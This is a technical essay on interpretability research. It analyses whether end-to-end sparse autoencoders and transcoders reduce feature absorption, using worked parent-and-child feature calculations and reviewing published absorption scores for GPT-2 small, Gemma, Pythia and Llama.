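This also does not depend on the exact form of the merged latents. The LessWrong post *looking for feature absorption automatically* proves perfect reconstruction for a slightly different pair, whose child latent reads both directions and has a bias of −1 so that it fires only when both features are present. The post describes absorption as a reparametrization of the features. Switching off the parent latent on a child input does distinguish the two decompositions, because it removes f₁ in the unmerged one and changes nothing in the merged one. End-to-end training never switches off individual latents, since it always passes the whole reconstruction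 forward.

The post tried to use such interventions to detect absorption in Gemma 2 2B. It looked for pairs of latents that never fire together but have similar effects on the latents of a later SAE. The similarity scores didn't form two groups, and examples that looked like absorption had scores at both ends of the range. One difficulty is that latents for two separate tokens, such as "Barack" and "Obama", can also have similar effects without ever firing together.

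### When later layers ignore one of the directions

So far, both features have affected the output. The calculation changes if one doesn't, because an end-to-end SAE can leave out a direction that has no downstream effect, while a local SAE still has to reconstruct it.

**If later layers do not use the child's direction,** the dictionary has to supply only f₁. One parent latent can do this by firing at 1 on every input where the parent is present, for an expected penalty of 0.25. A child latent that wrote f₂ would add to the penalty without improving the downstream output. The end-to-end loss therefore removes the incentive for absorption in this case, whereas a local SAE on the same data would still merge the two directions.

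It doesn't guarantee an intact parent, though. The dictionary could split the parent into two latents that both write f₁, with one firing on "short" and the other on all remaining S-words. Exactly one of them fires on each input, so the expected penalty is still 0.25 and the output is still correct. The second latent fails to fire on "short", as it would under absorption, but the loss is no higher. A limited number of latents somewhat discourages such duplicates, but a dictionary with spare latents may contain many.

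If later layers don't use the parent's direction, only f₂ affects the output. The dictionary with the lowest penalty then has one child latent, which writes f₂ and fires on 5% of inputs, for a penalty of 0.05. This dictionary has no parent latent, although a probe could still find the parent in the original activations.

This could easily happen with first letters. Chanin and colleagues found that after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, attention has moved the first-letter information away from the word's position. Representing it there would therefore do little to reduce an end-to-end SAE's loss. Even in earlier layers, knowing a word's first letter probably helps little in predicting what comes after it, because the training text is mostly ordinary prose.

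**If later layers use both directions,** the original result stands and absorption has the lower loss.

| Directions that affect the output | Cheapest dictionary | Expected L1 | What happens to the parent latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Merged | 0.27 | Silent on child inputs |
| Parent's only | One parent latent, or two that share its inputs | 0.25 | Intact, or with a hole at no extra cost |
| Child's only | One child latent | 0.05 | Disappears |

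Some evidence suggests that end-to-end SAEs discard directions that have little effect on the model's output. In layer 10 of GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues found a cluster of 593 latents from the local SAE that pointed away from the direction of greatest variation in the activations. Only two latents from the KL-plus-downstream SAE fell in that cluster. This SAE reproduced the direction almost perfectly at the first token position (a correlation of 0.996 between input and output) but poorly at other positions (0.262), where the direction had little functional importance.

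*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) rescaled the difference between an activation and its SAE reconstruction to various lengths and measured the effect on the model's output. For end-to-end SAEs, the KL divergence stayed low until a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. Errors from local SAEs behaved much like random perturbations. End-to-end training thus seems to produce errors in directions to which the network is insensitive, at least up to a certain size.

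In the examples that motivate this research, the child's direction is unlikely to be among those directions, because a language model must use more than the first letter of "short" to predict text well. The row with both directions is probably the relevant one for most word-level children.

### Exceptions and TopK

An end-to-end loss can reduce absorption when the implication has exceptions. On inputs with the child but not the parent (probability p₀₁), a child latent that writes a fraction δ of the parent's direction adds δf₁ by mistake. A local loss charges δ² for this. For small errors, the KL divergence is about ½hδ², where h measures how sensitive the output is to the parent's direction on such inputs. Merging also lowers the sparsity penalty by φp₁₁δ, if changes in decoder length are left out as before. The total is lowest at

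δ = φp₁₁ / (h · p₀₁)

or at 1 if that is smaller. The more the output depends on the parent, the less the child latent takes over. In a local SAE, every direction has the same weight (equivalent to h = 2), so a parent that matters a great deal gets no more protection than one that doesn't matter at all. Something similar should hold when the parent varies in strength, because a merged latent then writes the wrong amount of it on some inputs.

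But the formula doesn't help when the implication is strict. "Short" always starts with S, so p₀₁ is zero, the mistake never occurs, and h drops out.

When an input has more than k features, a local TopK SAE benefits from representing a parent and child with one latent, because this frees a latent for a feature it would otherwise drop. Under a KL loss, the SAE can drop a feature that has no effect on the output without increasing the loss, so it can keep the parent and child separate. An end-to-end TopK SAE might therefore show less absorption than a local one at the same k, because it has fewer features to represent. If all the features affect the output, merging is still the better solution.

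### The GPT-2 small experiments

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small before layers 2, 6 and 10, and did most of their analysis at layer 6. Each SAE had 46,080 latents, 60 times the width of the residual stream, and was trained on 400,000 text samples of 1,024 tokens. They varied the sparsity weight and measured how much the model's cross-entropy loss rose when they inserted each SAE. At the same L0, both types of end-to-end SAE raised the loss by less than 45% as much as local SAEs did.

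For closer study they picked three layer-6 SAEs with similar loss increases. They also listed SAEs with similar L0, and the choice makes quite a difference:

| Layer-6 SAE | Comparison | L0 | Live latents | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Similar loss | 69.4 | 26k | 0.145 |
| KL-only | Similar loss | 27.5 | 22k | 0.144 |
| KL-plus-downstream | Both | 36.8 | 15k | 0.125 |
| Local | Similar L0 | 42.8 | 21k | 0.228 |
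| KL-only | Similar L0 | 39.7 | 25k | 0.099 |

A latent is live if it fired at least once on 500,000 tokens. At similar loss, both end-to-end SAEs have fewer live latents than the local SAE, as one would expect if they split features less. But at similar L0, the KL-only SAE has more live latents than the local SAE (25k against 21k). This also happens at layer 2 (20k against 18k), but not at layer 10.

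KL-plus-downstream has a low count of live latents in both comparisons at layer 6, but this may partly come from the optimiser. Braun and colleagues noticed that runs with larger gradients ended with fewer live latents, and that a higher learning rate also reduced the count with little loss in performance. At layers 2 and 6, the KL-plus-downstream runs had by far the largest gradients and only 15k to 18k live latents. At layer 10 their gradients were small, and they had 25k live latents, the same as KL-only.

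To look for splitting more directly, Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. They treated high similarity as a sign of splitting because split latents tend to point in similar directions. Among the three SAEs with similar loss, the local SAE's average similarity was 0.04 higher than the KL-plus-downstream SAE's (95% interval 0.037 to 0.043) and 0.166 higher than the KL-only SAE's (0.163 to 0.168). These intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

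Some individual latents also suggest less splitting in the KL-plus-downstream SAE. The local SAE had separate latents for "by" in contexts such as "led by", "stop by", "Directed by" and "killed by", while the KL-plus-downstream latents in the same region fired on "by" or "from" across a broad range of contexts. That region held 31 local latents and 20 KL-plus-downstream ones, and a similar region for "at" held 19 and 11. The KL-plus-downstream SAE therefore had 65% and 58% as many latents as the local SAE in these regions, close to the 58% for live latents overall, so the lower counts may just reflect a smaller dictionary. The 'difference was reversed for tokens that mark the start of a new document, where the region held 48 KL-plus-downstream latents and 2 local ones.

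The two end-to-end losses differ most in how stable their results are. Local SAEs trained from two different seeds learned similar directions, as did KL-plus-downstream SAEs, but KL-only SAEs learned quite different ones. Evidently, many dictionaries produce nearly the same output, and the KL term alone doesn't determine which one is learned. An absorption score from a single KL-only SAE could therefore reflect its seed more than its loss. KL-only SAEs also had much larger reconstruction errors at every later layer, which fits the worry that they reach the right output through different computations from the original model's.

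### Cosine similarity and absorption

None of these measurements shows whether a parent latent fires on inputs that contain its child features. Nearest-neighbour similarity compares only decoder directions, whereas an absorbed parent latent fails to fire on some inputs where it should. Two latents for uppercase L and lowercase l might have very similar decoder directions yet together fire on every instance of the letter.

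Absorption can also leave the decoder directions far apart. In the two-feature example, merging raises the cosine similarity between the parent and child latents from 0 to about 0.71 because the two features are equally strong. But the real "short" latent that Chanin and colleagues studied had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, while the main S latent had about 0.6. If the two latents shared only the S direction, their similarity to each other would be about 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.07. The "short" latent probably has a closer neighbour, perhaps a latent for another word about length, which would determine its contribution to the average. A dictionary could therefore absorb the first letter into thousands of word latents and hardly change that average.

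It is unclear whether the similarity statistic tracks splitting. Across runs of the same type, Braun and colleagues found that similarity rose as the number of live latents fell. If higher similarity meant more splitting, the smaller dictionaries should have had lower similarity. They called the result perhaps surprising and suggested that similarity depends more on L0 or on the model's performance. In almost all runs, similarity was lowest for KL-only training and highest for local training, so the losses do seem to produce different geometry, but it is less clear what that means for parent and child features.

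Matching on loss causes a separate problem. The local SAE in the main comparison has 2.5 times the L0 of the KL-only SAE, and a higher L0 tends to reduce absorption whatever the loss. An absorption test on these three SAEs would therefore be biased towards the local one. Matching on loss is a reasonable way to find the sparsest account of a given level of performance, but it can't isolate the objective's effect on absorption.

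Braun and colleagues' interpretability scores can depend on whether the SAEs are matched on loss or L0. They had one language model write an explanation of each latent from five strongly activating examples, and another use it to predict the latent's activations. At layer 6, KL-plus-downstream scored 0.10 higher than the local SAE when their losses were similar. When their L0 was similar, it scored 0.01 lower, which is not a detectable difference. The scores don't measure absorption, because the test also drew on strongly activating examples, and an absorbed parent looks normal on those.

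### KL fine-tuning and its absorption scores

Karvonen (2025) reports the first absorption results for end-to-end SAEs in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*. Karvonen wanted most of the benefit of end-to-end training without the added computation. Computing the KL divergence requires running the whole language model at every step, and it rules out training on stored, shuffled activations.

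The recipe is to train an ordinary SAE on reconstruction error and switch to a combined loss for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training budget:

loss = ½ · (‖a − â‖² + α · KL)

For each batch, α is the current reconstruction error divided by the current KL divergence, so that the two terms have equal weight. ReLU SAEs keep their sparsity penalty, and TopK SAEs need none. The learning rate starts low and falls to zero.

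This reduced the gap in cross-entropy loss between the original model and the model with the SAE by 20–50%. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at k = 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time. At k = 20 it did worse and hadn't fully converged.

The argument about the two features also holds for the combined loss. Both decompositions have the same reconstruction error and the same KL divergence, so fine-tuning adds no new pressure to separate a parent from its child.

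Karvonen's other experiments also suggest that most of the improvement in loss from fine-tuning comes from correcting something simpler than absorption. A rank-2 update to the SAE's weights, which can change them along only two directions, gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. An absorbed parent latent has a different exception for each child, so making it fire again on thousands of words would take many separate changes to its encoder and to the child latents' decoders. In three of the four configurations that Karvonen checked, fine-tuning also changed the decoder more than the encoder, which determines whether the parent fires.

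Karvonen ran two comparisons on SAEBench. One took ReLU and TopK SAEs from the public SAEBench collection, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and fine-tuned them for 15 million tokens. The results were mixed:

- ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and on RAVEL, which tests whether an intervention can change one fact about an entity without changing others. They got worse on Spurious Correlation Removal.
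- TopK SAEs changed less and less consistently. They improved on Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation and got worse on RAVEL and on a test of unlearning.

Karvonen's discussion of these runs doesn't say how absorption changed for either type, and gives no absorption numbers.

The other comparison does cover absorption. It included three sets of SAEs: one trained end-to-end on 500 million tokens, one trained on reconstruction error for 475 million, and one trained the same way and then fine-tuned on a further 25 million. The end-to-end SAEs had similar cross-entropy scores to the fine-tuned ones but did notably worse on absorption, RAVEL and the two tests that switch off latents. A lower SAEBench absorption score means more absorption, so the end-to-end SAEs showed more of it than the fine-tuned ones. Karvonen plots the scores for all three sets but mentions no repeat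 runs with other seeds.

These SAEs fix the number of active latents, so the comparison probably avoids unequal L0. But it doesn't test either of Braun and colleagues' losses, because Karvonen's version includes the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer and omits the errors at later layers.

The equal-reconstruction argument implies that end-to-end training won't cure absorption, but it doesn't explain why absorption should get worse. Karvonen suggests that the drop in some scores could come from unshuffled data, since consecutive tokens from the same text are correlated. But the comparison SAEs, which used a reconstruction loss, were trained on the same data in the same order, so the order can explain the difference only if it does more harm under a KL loss. When Karvonen fine-tuned TopK SAEs with a batch size of 32 instead of 2, the SAEBench results barely changed.

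Alternatively, the KL term may give the first letter little weight because it rarely matters for predicting ordinary text. The main S latent might then write less of the S direction than the probe finds in the activations, while other latents contribute small amounts of it by accident. SAEBench would count that as absorption, even if no word latent had systematically taken over the letter. Karvonen makes the related point that end-to-end SAEs might be more faithful to the model's internal computations and still do worse on tests built around concepts that people find natural. An ablation test like the original absorption rate could help distinguish these explanations, at least in the earlier layers.

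No later paper appears to report an absorption score for an end-to-end SAE. None of the seven SAE types that Karvonen and colleagues trained for SAEBench is end-to-end. Braun and colleagues released their GPT-2 small SAEs, including the three layer-6 SAEs with L0 between 36.8 and 42.8, so a fairly well-matched comparison would take little compute. But GPT-2 small may be a poor model to test if it represents spelling as weakly as Pythia-160M seems to.

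## Do transcoders keep parent and child apart?

Unlike an end-to-end SAE, a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its latents have to represent both when a feature is present and what the layer does with it. If the layer responds the same way to every word that starts with S, a single latent for that feature would seem the natural way to represent the response.

### Three designs

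The basic transcoder, from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, takes the MLP's input x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec · z + b_dec

Its loss is

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + …)

Only the target differs from the loss of a local SAE: it is the MLP's output instead of x itself.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a dense linear path to make the skip transcoder:

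f(x) = W₂ · TopK(W₁ · x + b₁) + W_skip · x + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are the encoder and decoder, and TopK replaces the L1 penalty. The matrix W_skip acts on every input and has no sparsity limit. A transcoder with few active latents can apply only a low-rank linear map to a given input, but the MLP's own map has a fairly high rank. W_skip is meant to make up this difference in rank.

The third design, the cross-layer transcoder, comes from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's account of its method for tracing a model's computation. Its latents read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, the latents at that layer and the predicted MLP output are

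aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ · xˡ)

ŷˡ = W_dec¹→ˡ · a¹ + W_dec²→ˡ · a² + … + W_decˡ→ˡ · aˡ

JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The loss adds up the squared errors of all the layers and a sparsity penalty over all the latents:

loss = Σₗ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ · Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Here yˡ is the true MLP output, and dᵢ is the concatenation of all of latent i's decoder directions. Tanh is nearly linear for small values and levels off at 1 for large ones, so the penalty lies between L1 and a count of active latents.

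All three designs look only as far as MLP outputs. None of their losses includes the model's next-token predictions.

### What the loss prefers for one parent and one child

None of these papers works through a parent–child pair, so the following calculation is new. The parent f₁ and the child f₂ are again orthogonal directions, now in the MLP's input, and the child never occurs without the parent. Let u₁ be the change in the MLP's output when the parent appears alone, and u₂ the further change when the child is also present. Apart from a constant that the decoder bias supplies, the output is u₁ on parent-only inputs and u₁ + u₂ on child inputs. This holds however nonlinear the MLP is, because the child never appears alone and u₂ includes the full change from adding it to the parent.

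In the parent-plus-child decomposition, one latent writes u₁ and the other writes u₂. With decoder directions of length one, they fire at ‖u₁‖ and ‖u₂‖ on a child input. In the merged decomposition, a single latent points along u₁ + u₂ and fires at ‖u₁ + u₂‖. The encoders from the δ proof make each latent fire on the right inputs, so both decompositions predict the MLP's output exactly and only the sparsity penalty separates them. By the triangle inequality,

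‖u₁ + u₂‖ ≤ ‖u₁‖ + ‖u₂‖

and the two sides are equal only if u₁ and u₂ point the same way or one of them is zero. Otherwise merging is cheaper.

So far this is the result for a local SAE with new symbols. The difference is that the angle between u₁ and u₂ now depends on the MLP. If both responses have length one, and the parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%, the penalties are as follows:

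| Angle between u₁ and u₂ | Merged latent on a child input | Expected L1, parent-plus-child | Expected L1, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 60° | 1.73 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 120° | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

At 0°, the child has the same effect on the MLP's output as more of the parent. One latent can then describe both, firing at 1 on the parent alone and at 2 on child inputs. The L1 penalty is the same as with two latents, but under TopK only one latent counts toward the limit instead of two. The parent latent stays on for every input it should cover, and no child latent is necessary.

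At 180° the child cancels the parent's response. Suppose an MLP responds to plural nouns by promoting the ending "-s", except for irregular plurals such as "mice". "Plural" is the parent and "irregular plural" is the child. The MLP writes nothing on "mice", so the dictionary with the lowest expected penalty, 0.20, has one latent that fires only on regular plurals. A dictionary with separate parent and child latents would have an expected penalty of 0.30, because both latents would fire on "mice", with the child cancelling the parent's output. The single latent accurately describes the layer. Judged against a probe for "plural" on the MLP's input, it would still have a false negative on each "mice", so a gap in a transcoder latent can reflect the MLP's own behaviour instead of a training artefact.

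The child may also have no effect on the MLP's output, in which case u₂ is zero and a single parent latent suffices, with a penalty of 0.25. As with an end-to-end loss, two latents that divide the parent's inputs between them would incur the same penalty, so the loss allows an intact parent but doesn't require one. A transcoder meets this condition more easily than an end-to-end SAE, because it can drop the child if the child doesn't affect the output of one MLP, whereas an end-to-end SAE can drop it only if it doesn't affect the output of the whole network. That may be common for a single MLP, since many distinctions between words probably make no difference to a particular layer.

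Here too, merging parent and child into one latent under TopK frees a slot on inputs with more active features than slots. The squared error from a missed response is its squared length, so leaving out features that barely affect the MLP's output adds the least error.

Exceptions to the implication help somewhat more than they do in a local SAE. If the child sometimes occurs without its parent (probability p₀₁) and the MLP then responds with u₂ alone, the earlier calculation carries over, and the child latent takes over this fraction of the parent's response:

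δ = λp₁₁ / (2p₀₁ · ‖u₁‖)

or all of it if the formula gives more than 1. The more strongly the MLP responds to the parent, the less of it the child latent takes over. As before, there is no such protection when the implication is strict.

### What a skip path could carry

With only two features, the skip path of a skip transcoder could produce the whole output, and no latent would have to fire. A matrix that sends f₁ to u₁ and f₂ to u₂ gives the right output with neither feature, with the parent alone and with both, even when the child cancels the parent. In a real layer, the latents produce what the skip path can't, because the same matrix has to serve more features than there are dimensions, and because many responses depend on thresholds or combinations of features, which a linear map can't reproduce.

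Suppose the MLP's response to the parent is nearly linear and its response to the child is not. The skip path can supply u₁ whenever the parent is present, without adding to the sparsity penalty. The child latent writes only u₂, because adding u₁ again would overshoot. The expected penalty falls to 0.05 and the child latent does not absorb the parent, but the dictionary no longer has a parent latent. The parent's effect is now part of the skip path's dense matrix, which Paulo and colleagues leave for future work to interpret.

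The skip path might also carry only part of the parent's response, which would weaken the incentive to merge but not remove it. If the skip path supplies half of u₁ and the parent and child responses are orthogonal, merging the other half with the child's response saves 0.38 per child input, compared with 0.59 when the latents have to supply all of u₁.

The skip path also distorts the SAEBench score. When it writes part of the letter direction, the main latents can supply too little of that direction even if they fire on every S-word. The score then counts small contributions from unrelated latents as absorption.

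### Absorption scores for skip transcoders

Paulo and colleagues report the most extensive absorption measurements on transcoders. They trained SAEs on the MLP outputs of Pythia 160M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and skip transcoders on the same layers. For Pythia, they also trained plain transcoders. All the dictionaries used TopK, with k set to 32, 64 or 128, and were trained on 8 billion tokens with squared error as the only loss. Those in the main comparison have 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M and 131,072 for the two larger models.

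Their absorption scores are percentages, and unlike the numbers that SAEBench publishes, a higher score means more absorption:

| Model and layer | SAE | Skip transcoder | Plain transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 36.3 ± 20.2 | 28.6 ± 13.3 | |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 14 | 33.1 ± 19.4 | 25.0 ± 18.4 | |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 26.3 ± 23.7 | 53.3 ± 19.6 | |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 24.4 ± 22.0 | 18.8 ± 29.5 | |
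| Pythia 160M, layer 0 | 95.5 ± 5.9 | 60.3 ± 16.3 | 54.1 ± 10.5 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 2 | 14.5 ± 14.3 | 33.5 ± 14.8 | 47.4 ± 19.2 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 19.3 ± 18.7 | 40.5 ± 17.5 | 62.2 ± 26.2 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 6 | 8.2 ± 15.8 | 31.3 ± 25.7 | 15.6 ± 18.9 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 8 | 18.1 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 21.7 | 82.9 ± 23.6 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 10 | 36.4 ± 28.9 | 33.9 ± 25.1 | 30.5 ± 29.9 |
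| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 0 | 80.7 ± 12.7 | 4.7 ± 2.8 | |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 2 | 30.2 ± 22.1 | 42.3 ± 5.1 | |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 4 | 46.7 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 27.5 | |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 6 | 82.6 ± 8.7 | 36.0 ± 14.6 | |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 8 | 66.1 ± 12.7 | 75.1 ± 10.3 | |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 10 | 44.7 ± 21.0 | 52.3 ± 16.2 | |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 12 | 9.4 ± 11.0 | 45.4 ± 18.9 | |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 14 | 0.1 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 19.9 | |

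The skip transcoder scores lower than the SAE at 7 of the 18 layers. Averaged over layers, the skip transcoders and SAEs score 31.4 and 30.0 on Gemma, 40.8 and 32.0 on Pythia, and 46.1 and 45.1 on Llama. The plain transcoders on Pythia average 48.8. Across all 18 layers, the skip transcoders average 3.7 points higher than the SAEs, but the standard error is about 7 points if the layers are treated as independent, so the difference is indistinguishable from zero.

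That average also hides large differences between layers. At layer 0 of Llama the SAE scores 80.7 and the skip transcoder 4.7, while at layer 14 the SAE scores 0.1 and the skip transcoder 52.0. Leaving out layer 0 of Llama and Pythia would widen the skip transcoders' disadvantage from 3.7 points to 11. The SAE may score so high at layer 0 because an MLP's output there depends largely on the current token, so a dictionary could do well by giving many tokens their own latents. Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is almost the same size as the dictionary. But this doesn't explain why the skip transcoder scores so low there.

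The paper doesn't define its ± values, but they are presumably standard deviations across letters. They can't be standard errors over 26 letters, because many are about 20, and the standard error for scores between 0 and 100 would be at most about 10. If they are standard deviations, the standard error for a single layer is around 4 points, and the biggest gaps between dictionaries are too large to come from the choice of letters alone. The training seed or an unstable choice of main latent could still explain these gaps, since the tables give only one dictionary of each type per layer.

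The comparison is fair on sparsity, because TopK fixes L0. It is less fair on reconstruction, especially for Gemma, where the SAEs explain only 17–22% of the variance in the MLP's output and the skip transcoders explain 67–82%. SAEs that reconstruct so little may lack many of the features that would absorb first letters in a better dictionary. Pythia 160M may also represent spelling too weakly for a good test, and the transcoder scores may mix vectors from the MLP's input and output spaces.

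Paulo and colleagues describe these results in conflicting ways. In their introduction, they list absorption among the things that transcoders improve. Later they say that absorption is similar in the two kinds of dictionary and that the results are noisy, and they conclude that transcoders and skip transcoders "can exhibit it just as much as SAEs". In an appendix, they add that there was no reason to expect transcoders to do better. The scores support the later statements. So does the calculation above, in which the transcoder objective favors keeping the parent intact only for particular kinds of MLP response.

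The paper's main result, that transcoder latents are more interpretable, is compatible with this. In one of its tests, a language model reads a description of a latent and judges which of 100 text excerpts activate it. Accuracy rose from 75.8% for SAEs to 79.6% for skip transcoders on Gemma, and from 71.7% to 79.4% on Llama. Transcoders also produced fewer false positives, meaning excerpts that fit the description but don't activate the latent. Absorption would cause such false positives, so this is weak evidence in the transcoders' favour. It is weak because half of the excerpts are chosen to activate the latent, and the others will seldom contain one of the few words that absorption makes it miss.

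### A second set of scores

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) asked whether sparse dictionaries improve on the neurons an MLP already has. They ran SAEBench on the neurons, on SAEs trained on MLP outputs and, for some models, on transcoders. Their main results include a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B but none for Llama 3.1 8B, because they knew of no public one.

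At layer 13 of Gemma, where a higher score again means more absorption, they found:

| Dictionary | Absorption | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.087 ± 0.173 | 0.699 |
| Transcoder | 0.025 ± 0.116 | 0.637 |
| All MLP neurons | 0.000 ± 0.001 | 1.000 |
| Ten most active MLP neurons | 0.000 ± 0.001 | 0.160 |
| Neurons of a randomly initialised model | 0.007 ± 0.013 | 1.000 |

The SAE and the transcoder both come from Gemma Scope and are fairly well matched. Each has about 16,000 latents. The transcoder's L0 is 89, and the SAEs were chosen to have an L0 near 100. The transcoder scores lower, but the gap of 0.062 is much smaller than either error bar. Ye and colleagues also loaded the transcoder into SAEBench's code for ordinary SAEs, so the same mismatch between input and output spaces probably affects its score.

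A low score doesn't establish that a dictionary has a good parent latent. In the bottom row, neurons from a randomly initialised model score 0.007, better than either trained dictionary, even though the model has learned nothing about spelling. Gemma's own neurons score zero, even when only ten can be active at once. A possible explanation is that no sparsity penalty was applied to those neurons, so training gave no incentive to merge parents into children. But that is hard to test with a score on which random neurons also do well.

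Paulo and colleagues report an SAE score of 33.1% at layer 14, while Ye and colleagues report 8.7% at layer 13. Width and sparsity could account for much of this gap, because the Gemma dictionaries in Paulo and colleagues' main comparison are eight times as wide and have about a third as many active latents, and both differences tend to increase absorption. Although the two SAEs are on neighbouring layers, the gap between them is much larger than the gap between the SAE and transcoder averages for Gemma in either paper.

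Two small manual studies give opposite impressions of whether transcoder latents are more specific than SAE latents, which matters because latents for single words are the ones that absorb first-letter features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reports a blind inspection of 50 latents from a Pythia 410M transcoder and 50 from an SAE on the same MLP's input. Among the interpretable latents, 6 of 41 from the transcoder and 16 of 38 from the SAE seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context. One member of Ye and colleagues' team did a similar blind comparison on Gemma and judged that 16 of 50 transcoder latents tracked surface patterns such as a particular word, compared with 6 of 50 latents from an SAE on the MLP's output. The two studies used different models, layers and SAE positions, so neither result seems safe to generalise.

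### Do transcoder latents follow the MLP's neurons?

A transcoder imitates a layer that already has neurons. If some of them respond to general features, the transcoder may copy those neurons instead of splitting the features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for such copies in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They called a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the same neuron. These latents make up a small part of most dictionaries, but in late layers they often account for about half of all activations.

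Neuron features rarely split. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a matched neuron typically has two latents, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones. A second latent for the same sign is unusual, but one neuron in layer 21, which tracks position within a line of text, has two that respond at slightly different positions. Widening the dictionary from 32,000 to 1 million latents raised the number of neuron features only from about 8,100 to 11,500, with a peak of 14,200 at an intermediate width. By contrast, the base64 latents in Bricken and colleagues' SAEs became more numerous as the dictionary grew.

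Shabalin and Piotrowski write that splitting and absorption do not appear in their transcoders by default. But their evidence on splitting covers only latents that match neurons, which are a minority of the dictionary, and several of their other results are consistent with absorption.

Neuron features fire only about a third as often as the neurons they match. Some of this difference must come from the transcoder's stricter sparsity, but it would also appear if more specific latents covered the remaining cases. In the width experiment, k stayed at 64 as the dictionary grew, but the share of activations that came from neuron features fell from 25% to about 13%, so other latents had taken their slots.

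A latent can be highly similar to a neuron and still have gaps. In the δ example, the encoder of a fully absorbed parent latent is f₁ − f₂, which has a cosine of 0.71 with f₁ and would pass the 0.7 similarity threshold. With an activation threshold, an even smaller change to the encoder can create a gap. If the latent has to reach 0.8 before it fires, subtracting just over 0.2 of a child's direction is enough to stop it from firing on that child. The encoder could do this for more than 20 orthogonal children before its cosine with f₁ dropped to 0.7.

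The transcoders also have many specific latents that could cause absorption. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the latent in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected the phrase. For 76% of the phrases, the example that activated that latent most strongly contained the phrase, compared with 0% for individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents these phrases as units.

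They report how often a latent's closest neuron is among the 128 most active neurons when the latent fires. They call this "absorption", but it is different from feature absorption. It is 63% for a Gemma Scope transcoder, compared with about 1% by chance, so many latents seem to fire on part of what a neuron responds to, as children of that neuron would. This can be useful when a neuron mixes unrelated meanings, because dividing it up makes the description clearer without losing a general concept. For example, one neuron in their study fires on "red", "transparent" and "display", and some transcoder latents pick out only "red".

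Another of their measurements, which compares Jacobians, could in principle distinguish the two decompositions. An MLP's Jacobian is the matrix describing how its output changes when its input changes slightly. Suppose the MLP still responds separately to the two directions on a child input, so that its Jacobian is u₁f₁ᵀ + u₂f₂ᵀ. The parent-plus-child transcoder has exactly this Jacobian. The merged transcoder has the right output, but its only active latent reads f₂, so its Jacobian is (u₁ + u₂)f₂ᵀ. If u₁ and u₂ are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine similarity between this matrix and the MLP's is only 0.5. A small increase in the parent's strength would change the MLP's output but not the merged transcoder's.

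Shabalin and Piotrowski found low similarity at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, about 0.3 for the whole transcoder. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other latents together reached about 0.05. Merged latents would produce such a mismatch, but so would many other errors, including latents with no counterpart in the MLP, so the result doesn't measure absorption. It does show that a transcoder can predict an MLP's outputs fairly well and still misrepresent how those outputs depend on the input. The standard transcoder losses do nothing to prevent this.

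### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

The calculation for a single MLP also applies to a cross-layer transcoder if u₁ and u₂ are the concatenated responses of all the MLPs from the latent's layer onwards. The triangle inequality still favours merging, but the exceptions become rarer because they must hold across all of those MLPs. The child latent is unnecessary only if none of them responds to the child, and an inactive parent latent is accurate only if the child cancels the parent's effect in every one.

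The tanh penalty gives a stronger incentive to merge than L1 does. With orthogonal responses of equal length, merging reduces an L1 penalty on a child input by 29%. Once activations are large enough for tanh to level off, each active latent adds about the same penalty regardless of its strength, so replacing two latents with one halves the penalty. At the usual rates, merging lowers the expected penalty from 0.30 to 0.25 under tanh, compared with 0.27 under L1.

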